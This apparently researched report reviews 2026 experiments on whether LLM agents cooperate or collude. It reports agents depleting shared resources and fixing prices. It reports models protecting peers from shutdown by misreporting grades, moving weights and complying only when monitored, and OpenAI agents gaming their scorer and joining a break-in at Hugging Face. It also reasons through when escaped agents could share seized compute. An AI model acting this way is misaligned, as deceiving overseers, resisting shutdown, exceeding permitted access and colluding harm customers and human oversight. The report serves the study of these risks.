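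GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 preserved the reserve when renewal could cover demand. In the scarcest version, they depleted or nearly depleted it in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20 of 24, depending on the model. More than 90% of the energy that the households had to take from the grid came in the second half of the run, so the agents themselves faced the consequences of their earlier use.

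The researchers then calculated two plans for comparison. In the first, a planner who counted the needs of all four households preserved the reserve. In the second, households that cared only about themselves also preserved it, as long as each gave every round at least 95% of the weight of the one before. At 90%, they drained it about as badly as the models had. The weight falls by half after about 13 rounds at 95%, and after fewer than 7 at 90%.

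On this evidence, the agents behaved as if they were impatient, since selfish but patient agents would have saved the reserve. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that they measured the reserve, not what caused the agents' choices. Poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve renews itself, or failure to coordinate could all produce the same measurements. Longer reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, which suggests that poor planning was a large part of its problem. It made no significant difference to the other two models.

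### Too many requests at once

Agents can also overload a resource that never runs out. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had agents decide each round whether to request one unit from a system with fixed capacity. The agents often did worse than if they had tossed coins, and the more capable ones caused more failures. They also formed what Mori and Johnson call tribes, of which 27.3% were aggressive, 24.7% conservative and 48.1% opportunistic.

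Agents that decide alike can easily do worse than agents that each decide independently by tossing a coin. Suppose seven agents use a system that can serve four. If each tosses its own coin, five or more of them make a request in about 23% of rounds. If all seven follow the same coin, they overload the system half the time and leave it idle the other half. Copies of one model may have this problem whenever success depends on some of them acting differently from the rest.

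The evidence that agents form tribes is less convincing. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a game of this kind with seven agents, using GPT-2 and models of similar size (124 to 410 million parameters), which are tiny and very old by current standards. The game's software also had a loyalty rule that moved a dissatisfied agent to whichever tribe best matched its disposition. Because the software formed the tribes, the experiment can show how tribes affect a shared system, but it provides little evidence about whether modern agents would form them.

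### Withholding help that costs nothing

In all of these games, an agent that restrains itself gives something up in the short run. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents cooperate when they give up nothing by doing so. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and work on tasks that need four pieces. An agent can ask others for the pieces it lacks, and an agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy. Sending is free and does not affect the sender's own revenue. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

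A simple program completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for pieces, sending them and submitting finished work promptly. To find out why the models completed fewer, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggests that they withheld pieces. A low score when software answered all the requests suggests instead that the agents could not ask for the right pieces or hand in finished work.

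| Model | Score in the ordinary game | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing but disorganised. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, did nearly perfect work when software guaranteed the answers, but it did not supply them itself. In 39.3% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

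The score for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the ordinary game it answered about 95% of the requests it received, yet its output fell by two-thirds when software made the requests automatically. Perhaps the number of automatic requests confused it. If so, that column does not measure willingness alone, and the case against o3 depends more on its notes.

o3 gained nothing from this behaviour, so calling it selfish would be misleading. It seems to have acted as if it were bargaining, although there was nothing to bargain over. Its output almost tripled when it received a bonus for each piece it shared, worth a tenth as much as a completed task. Such habits would hamper a conspiracy as much as an honest team, but the effect of so small a bonus suggests that they would be easy to overcome in either.

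The failures in these studies have at least three causes, which call for different remedies. Small models in GovSim seem to miscalculate, and telling them the right number helps. Agents playing kings and households take too much too early, even for their own good, and most of them need more than the sum or longer thinking to correct this. Some models withhold help that would cost them nothing until someone pays them for it. Of these weaknesses, miscalculation is the one that better models are most likely to lose, so it is an unreliable safeguard against collusion.

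### Laws that remove a member

When agents do not restrain themselves, their group can try to restrain them with rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended GovSim so that agents write laws for the lake as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel someone.

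Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35, and an agent that runs out of savings drops out for good. The lake can yield 50 fish a round in the easy version. In the harshest version, its capacity shrinks to 56, so it can yield only 28, enough for four agents.

Rehm ran eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each. In the easy version, all agents got through the twelve rounds without starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance. In the harshest version, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

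Laws to expel a named member made up 16.9% of all proposals, but voters passed only 1.6% of them, compared with 35.4% of catch limits. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 expulsion proposals would have removed two or more agents at once. Agents voted yes 6% of the time when they would have been expelled themselves, and only 18% of the time when they would have stayed.

To find out what put the voters off, Rehm took one law from the records and changed only its timing and what the ballot showed. The law received 8.3% of votes in favour when it expelled a named agent at once, and 54.7% when it would expel someone in a later round and the ballot named nobody. The voters had noticed the removal, since two-thirds of them mentioned it in their reasons for voting. Adding a line that named the agent to be expelled lowered approval to 32.6%, mostly because agents turned against laws that would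 remove them.

People also find it easier to agree on a penalty before they know who will suffer it. So a colluding group might well fail to vote out a member who has become careless, but it might agree early on to a rule that has software expel careless members. An overseer that reads only the agents' current decisions could miss such a rule until it takes effect.

Rehm's results also strongly support the sceptical reading, because little in them looks like a settled attitude to sacrifice. In the harshest version, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. Telling voters that the law required a documented violation and a prior warning, which this case lacked, cut approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the agent would not survive cut approval by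 only 10 points.

Two other changes each raised survival in the harshest version to 27.5%. The first was a treasury of 100 units, which let the groups share out savings, and they almost stopped proposing expulsions. The second was switching on the models' extended reasoning, which made them propose and pass more expulsions. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised survival to only 15%, and that increase could have been due to chance.

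### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Restraint is easier to rely on if it is in each agent's own interest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four mechanisms that can create this incentive. They tested six models in four social dilemmas and told every agent to maximise its own points. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player therefore gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does.

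After each round, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again. If both always cooperate, each can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A player who defects against a partner who never forgives gets 3 points in the first round and can expect 4 more afterwards, for a total of 7.

**Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

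**Mediation.** Each player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan is public. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and both players get 2 points if both delegate.

Players can make **contracts** that set payments based on what each player does. If anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 point and the other player with 2. Each player then scores higher by cooperating, whatever the other does.

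Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these except the simpler form of reputation can support cooperation among perfectly rational players. If the game has several rounds, it must also be likely enough to continue. The simpler form of reputation has a similar but weaker guarantee. The agents had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use. In the table, a score of 0 is what players get if everyone defects, and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

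| Mechanism | Average of six models | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Average after weaker models lose ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
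| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism such as mediation or contracts, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the other models exploited it. With mediation or contracts, the newer models all earned much more, while GPT-4o still earned the least. GPT-4o sometimes picked actions at random to remain unpredictable, even after working out which action was better. A model's cooperation rate in a single game is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave when cooperation is rewarded.

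The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to whichever model earns more. With repetition, mediation or contracts, this switching raised cooperation close to its maximum, because agents that failed to cooperate earned less. Without any of these mechanisms, it lowered cooperation slightly.

An enforceable contract can secure cooperation but leave one side with a poor share of the proceeds. Under contracts, Gemini earned more than full cooperation would have given it, which was possible only at other players' expense, either by receiving payments from them or by defecting while they cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under contracts, less than it earned with repetition, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice.

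Reputation had disappointing results, and giving agents more information about past partners made it work less well, perhaps because the models could not make good use of a long history. Each combination of models had only three runs, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any single pairing.

Punishment, another familiar remedy, has worked poorly with these agents. Borah, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found in SanctSim, a public goods game with penalties, that reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and contributed less themselves. Punishment also backfired with some models in Bin Tareaf's public goods game. Punishing a free rider costs the punisher while everyone else benefits, so a model that reasons well about its own payoff has reason to leave punishment to others.

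Reasoning seems to bring agents closer to whatever the rules reward, and does not simply make them selfish. Extended reasoning helped Rehm's fishing communities and Gemini's households, and in CoopEval the models without reasoning also defected. Rehm also cites Backmann and colleagues among the evidence that models behave less reliably when ethics and payoffs conflict, which fits this pattern.

### Spoils that no outside body polices

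The two best mechanisms in CoopEval both depend on software that the players did not run. It carried out every payment and every decision of the mediator, so no player could break a deal. Agents that had escaped their overseer would have to run such software themselves. The agent in charge of it would then hold a position much like the king's in Borah's game, where most models that played the king ruined the pool.

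Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can keep to a sharing rule without an enforcer. Suppose three agents take 100 hours of machine time a day and share them equally. One of them could seize all 100 hours one day, but the others would then shut it out for good. If δ is the chance that the scheme survives from one day to the next, each agent can expect a total of 33⅓/(1 − δ) hours from sharing, which is more than 100 only if δ is above two-thirds. If an overseer had a better than one-in-three chance of ending the scheme each day, it would therefore be rational for each agent to seize the hours for itself, even if the overseer had not yet caught anyone.

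The calculation assumes that the other agents can exclude one that cheats. They could not do so if the cheat had used the 100 hours to make itself stronger, or if the prize was something that an agent seizes only once, such as permanent control of the system. In those cases the threat of future exclusion would not deter cheating, and the conflict reading is most likely to be right. Where the resource renews itself and no agent can take all of it permanently, CoopEval gives some reason to expect capable agents to share it without outside help.

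It is less clear whether real agents would respond to the overseer's odds. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 70% and 90%, and cooperation between fixed partners hardly changed. But cooperation can be rational in that game whenever the chance is at least 50%, so they did not test the range in which it should break down. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated more as the chance of another round fell, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

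## Do agents side with each other against people?

When the agents in CoopEval cooperated, nobody outside the game lost anything. In other experiments, someone else does lose when agents cooperate. Agents that set prices can keep them high at customers' expense, agents in a team can work together to beat a rival team, and an agent can protect another AI system from the people who supervise it. All three are collusion in the broad sense, but people fear only the last, because in the first two the agents are usually doing what their owners asked.

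### How prices stay high without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in a market where four firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most given what the others charge, they all charge about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 per period. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 per period from each.

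When all four firms charge 2.05, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by permanently dropping to 1.33, the firm can do no better than match them, and it then earns 0.12 less per period than before the cut. Two periods of retaliation therefore cost it more than it gained. A firm that expects retaliation will keep its price at 2.05 without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

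In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models price in this way. Two GPT-4 agents each ran a firm and set its prices for 300 periods. They saw all past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. Nothing in the prompt suggested cooperating or retaliating, or revealed that the competitor was also software.

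The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level in both, but they were clearly higher in the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the difference came from the prompt's emphasis. A company could therefore raise its customers' prices by accident when it rewords an instruction.

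The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. It set a substantially higher price. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price cuts and increases for several periods, a pattern that makes undercutting unprofitable. But the 239 sentences came from about 88,000, so avoiding price wars is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

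Lee put four firms in the market instead of two and varied which models ran them. The four models were cheap models from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods. In the table, a profit score of 0 means the firms earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopoly would.

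| Who ran the four firms | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

In most of GPT-5-nano's runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, so its low score does not mean that its firms competed.

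Lee's agents also don't fit the textbook account of collusion well. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. The firms adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped. After that, a firm newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next period only about one time in five, so rivals had little retaliation to fear. The high prices may result as much from the models' opening prices and how soon they stopped adjusting as from any strategy. In four runs, all the Gemini firms stayed at 3.00, which left each with less than half of the competitive profit, and in their notes they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Customers pay too much either way, but a price held out of inertia is weak evidence that an agent would stay loyal to a partner.

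Profits were unequal in mixed markets, where DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices up, but its partners charged a few cents less and took more customers. The arrangement survived because Gemini rarely responded. This is some evidence against the conflict reading, although a firm that has stopped adjusting its price hasn't really agreed to a small share.

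### Whether different agents collude less

These markets also test Drexler's argument that collusion becomes harder when there are more parties and they differ more. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The mixed markets in Lee's experiment had an average profit score of 0.31, against 0.40 for the single-model ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The market with one firm of each kind scored much lower than the single-model average, but that difference was also not significant after correcting for the number of line-ups compared.

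Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences in patience and access to price data lowered sellers' prices more than a difference in model size did. They ran the sellers on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and told some to care about long-run profit and others only about the present. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of the two was impatient, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. With only patient sellers, the increase was 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. A larger model paired with a smaller one still charged 21% more, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

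Buying agents from several vendors is therefore not a reliable way to prevent collusion. Giving the agents different goals and information looks more promising, though this evidence comes from agents that could communicate only through prices.

### Sellers that can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each agent's goal was to make as much profit as possible for its company. A lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Each seller could send the other sellers one message per round in ten sessions, but not in another ten.

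When the sellers could send messages, their private reasoning showed more intent to coordinate, and they asked for higher and more similar prices. But it is doubtful that this benefited them. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while total profit was $451 and $613 respectively, and the uncertainty intervals overlap for both measures. The higher asking prices probably lost the sellers some trades, since the buyers could refuse them.

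Pressure from management and a regulator had a clearer effect. When a message from the chief executive told sellers that management tracked the average price of their trades and would decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. A warning that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences lowered it to $86.24. With both messages it was $96.16, so the chief executive's threat almost completely outweighed the regulator's. These sellers seem to have sided with their employer more than with each other. They also raised the average price, which management said it tracked, without raising total profit.

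A forum post, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes tests of 13 models in a similar auction with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat channel. OpenAI's o3 read the records and scored how illegal each agent's conduct was, from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, and was 36% for Claude Opus 4. These scores are one model's judgements, and o3 was also among the models tested. The agents openly proposed minimum prices and took turns making the best sale. When sellers could not message each other, some arranged prices with a buyer instead to beat the other sellers. The agents allied with whoever could help them profit, which does not look like solidarity within a group.

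The prompt for that auction told each agent to maximise profit, described it as only an execution algorithm, and said that other systems handled risk checks. It did not forbid price fixing. An agent that forms a cartel under these instructions may break the law and harm customers, but it is not acting against its owner.

An experiment can test for disobedience only if the agents' owner has forbidden the behaviour. Lee cites one such experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which agents played pairs of firms deciding how much to produce. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Those agents disobeyed an instruction, though still in a game about making money.

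### Teams that compete with each other

According to a theory about human evolution, rivalry between groups and repeated dealings each do little for cooperation alone but a great deal together. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this on three small models. In each tournament, six copies of one model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompt called the two choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting the right answer. In the first version, every agent played every other agent. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the third, they formed teams but played everyone, including their teammates. They ran each version five times per model.

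| Share of cooperative choices | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most when the tournament combined repeated play with team competition, and the extra cooperation came mainly from games between teammates. The third model, Cogito, did not follow this pattern, but it also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game.

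A common enemy may have made agents loyal to their team, but the goal in the prompt changed along with the tournament, which could also explain their cooperation. Agents were told to seek the highest personal score in the first version, the highest group score in the second, and both in the third. Under the scoring in the prompt, two teammates together earn 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. An agent told to raise its group's score should therefore cooperate with teammates even if rivalry has no effect on it.

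The models also cooperated more in the combined version than with repeated play alone in the first round of a match, when they did not know who the opponent was. Qwen3's rate rose from 27% to 39%, and Phi-4's from 29% to 43%. This may have the same cause, since two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates. Researchers would have to keep the goal the same in all three versions to find out what rivalry adds. Murphy's *Survivor* game offers better evidence of unprompted group bias, because removed players slightly favoured finalists from their own model's company.

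### Agents that know they are similar

Copies of a model might cooperate without a team or a shared goal, because a player that expects its partner to reach the same decision has a reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under the rival view, causal decision theory, a player should ignore this connection unless its choice causes the other's.

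Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, using a score from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. As the score rose, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, which they began to do at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less as the score rose further, and never at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten decisions.

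CoopEval's payoffs show why a selfish player might switch in that range. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. Many models assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating then averages 2s points and defecting scores 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting then averages s + 3(1 − s) points, so cooperating is better only if s is above 75%.

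The models' written reasoning also points to self-interest rather than loyalty to other models. Their own payoff was an important consideration for every model, and the good of both players rarely came up. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other to reason as it does, not on whether the two are the same model.

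This kind of cooperation is easy to trigger but may not be reliable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that represented random noise, and three models cooperated when told that a similarity score was unavailable. Some cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they systematically rated it high.

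Larger groups were much harder. Kundu and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain this. Suppose that when one player changes its strategy, each of the others makes the same change with probability b. If no player then wants to change, each player's payoff falls short of the best they could all get by acting alike by at most

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹),

where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. If b is 0.9, the shortfall is at most 10% of R for two players but can be as much as 61% for ten. This is a limit and not a forecast, but it shows how quickly a small doubt about each partner adds up.

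The three agents that freed 100 hours of machine time could keep quiet without promising to if they are similar enough to expect the same choice from one another, as the collusion reading implies. That similarity could also help the overseer. If the overseer rewards every agent that reports, copies that reason this way should compare all reporting with all keeping quiet. Each would expect about 33 hours from silence, so all three should report if the reward is worth more than that to each of them. The reward would not work on agents that would rather protect a fellow AI system than take it.

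### Protecting another model from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Potter and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that side with each other against people. They tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. In each test, a model had a routine task that, if completed honestly, would lead to another AI agent, its peer, being shut down or deleted.

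An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, describes six scenarios. In four, the model graded its peer against a fixed standard that the researchers had made sure the peer would fail. In the other two, it managed files on a server that held the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model also came across a company file or stored memory that recorded its past work with the peer. The record included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. In some versions the prompt repeated this history, but the researchers never asked the model to protect anyone.

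All eight models protected their peers in at least some tests. They misreported the peer's performance, interfered with its shutdown, moved its weights, or followed the rules only when they believed someone was monitoring them. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more often, at rates of up to 99%. That is the highest rate for any combination of model and scenario, so it does not show how a typical model behaves. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

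Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found the same effect of a peer's presence in a separate experiment on four models. When the prompt mentioned a peer, the rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. Some models overrode shutdown decisions, some refused on principle and some complied fully. Potter and colleagues also recorded refusals, especially by the two Claude models, which sometimes called shutting down a peer unethical. Open refusal is a much smaller problem than deception, because the overseer can see it and give the task to someone else.

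The replication covered five of the original eight models and only the behaviours for which Potter and colleagues had found a significant effect. In most scenarios, the models again protected other agents more when the relationship was better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some of Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also could not reproduce their published Gemini figures when they reran their own unchanged software, possibly because Google had changed the model. The tendency therefore seems real, but the exact rates may change from month to month.

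### Why a model might protect a peer

Loyalty to other AI systems would be the most worrying explanation for an overseer. The replicators tested it by replacing the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, while keeping the history the same. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the AI peer and the human. This is good evidence against a strong bias towards AI systems, but it does not exclude a weaker one. The main text reports 50 runs per condition. At that sample size, a single comparison between two rates near 50% could easily miss a difference of 15 percentage points.

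A general dislike of causing harm better fits both the human comparison and Claude's refusals. *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026), a Duke University blog post, attributes two such ideas to the researchers. Models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty from their training data, or their safety training may have extended the rule against harm to cover deleting an AI partner. Dislike of harm alone would not explain why good colleagues got more protection than bad ones, since shutdown is equally final for both. The models also seem to repay past help, or to imitate people who do.

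Role-play is harder to rule out. A model that reads a detailed record of trust and then has to decide a colleague's fate might take this as a cue for a story about loyalty. *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* cites an Axios report that some critics blame the experiment's set-up and suspect that the models recognised a simulation. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention peer preservation (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). This addresses the objection that the researchers asked for the behaviour, but a record of trust can suggest a loyalty story without any instruction. Replacing the AI peer with a person doesn't settle the matter either, because the same story could be about loyalty to a human colleague.

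Yujin Potter made a more modest claim in reply to the critics, writing, "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." A false grade is a problem for an overseer who relies on one model to check another, whatever the motive. But the motive matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a model that gave false grades only to play along with a story might grade honestly in ordinary work.

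It is unlikely that two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.5 and the newer Kimi K3, simply misunderstood their instructions when they protected a peer. The replicators checked both models' written reasoning in the scenarios about the peer's weights. In 99% of the cases in which Kimi K2.5 protected its peer, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, as did most of Kimi K3's. However, another model classified most of the reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

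It is more plausible for small models. Among five versions of Qwen3.5, the smaller ones generally showed more peer-preservation, though it did not decline steadily with size. The smallest often failed to read the record of its relationship with the peer until the replicators added a reminder. If it protected the peer without reading that record, it could hardly have been repaying a favour.

More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on peer-preservation, which rose in Gemini 3 Flash, fell in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and showed no clear pattern in Kimi K3. Later training did not remove the behaviour from OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The combined rate of the four kinds of protection was 16.3 after the first stage of training on example answers, 17.5 after the next stage and 15.1 in the final model. With later training, the model moved its peer's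 weights less often, but it more often behaved well only when monitored. If larger models change in the same way, a developer who tests for only one kind of protection could mistake this shift for an improvement.

### A favour with nothing to divide

Protecting a peer is much simpler than joining a coalition. The model acts alone, while the peer offers or promises nothing in return and may not know it is being protected. There are no points or hours to share afterwards, so neither can cheat the other. High rates of peer-preservation therefore don't show that agents could agree on how to divide resources or turn down a better offer. In the July 2026 case, by contrast, many agents worked together.

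One of the six scenarios comes close to measuring how much risk a model will accept to help its peer. In one version, the model is told that it is being monitored and that disobedience will lead to retraining or replacement. In the other, it is told that nobody is monitoring it. A model that protects its peer only in the second version withdraws its help when helping becomes dangerous for the model itself, as the conflict reading would predict. But the first version combines monitoring with a penalty, so the model may be responding to the monitoring alone. Researchers could separate the two by adding a version with monitoring but no penalty.

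## The July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents cooperated unasked

The July 2026 case began as a test of hacking skill and, unlike the peer-preservation tests, was not designed to study cooperation. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They tried to mislead their automated scorer, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn more about the scorer.

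Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

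### An impossible task and a request for help

ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports OpenAI's count that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Most agents on the board had an impossible task and could pass only by cheating. Cotra explains in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had also trained them to keep trying when a task looked hopeless.

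On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task had no solution and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents had started another board earlier that day, but it never became as popular.

Within hours, the agents had a way to produce a correct answer to any of the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so they spent days on a problem that did not exist. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its answer by improper means, because they expected the scorer to fail it whatever it did afterwards.

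### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder, but it could use much more computing before its run ended. The founder wrote up its notes and passed them on. The new agent then became the main coordinator, dividing the problem into several lines of research and sending hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Many agents passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator.

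The agents seem to have been organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" that Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes. Most of the 30 agents never received work from the main coordinator, and its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11. By then other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face, including one that had made an important advance in it. Agents seem to have gained authority by having notes, a large budget or a discovery that others could use. The coordinators had no evident way to reward other agents or punish those that ignored them.

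Orders and plans made up a small share of the messages. Between July 7 and July 13, the investigators counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, and 3,810 that coordinated work. These counts are approximate because software sorted the messages by their wording.

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But by July 13 the agents had not found the general method they were seeking for getting past the scorer. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. MINT Research writes that the agents "coordinated, conflicted, duplicated work".

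### Agents that put their own runs at risk

The agents could answer some questions only through experiments that might ruin the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Such an agent had less to lose, but it would stop running before it could use what the others learned.

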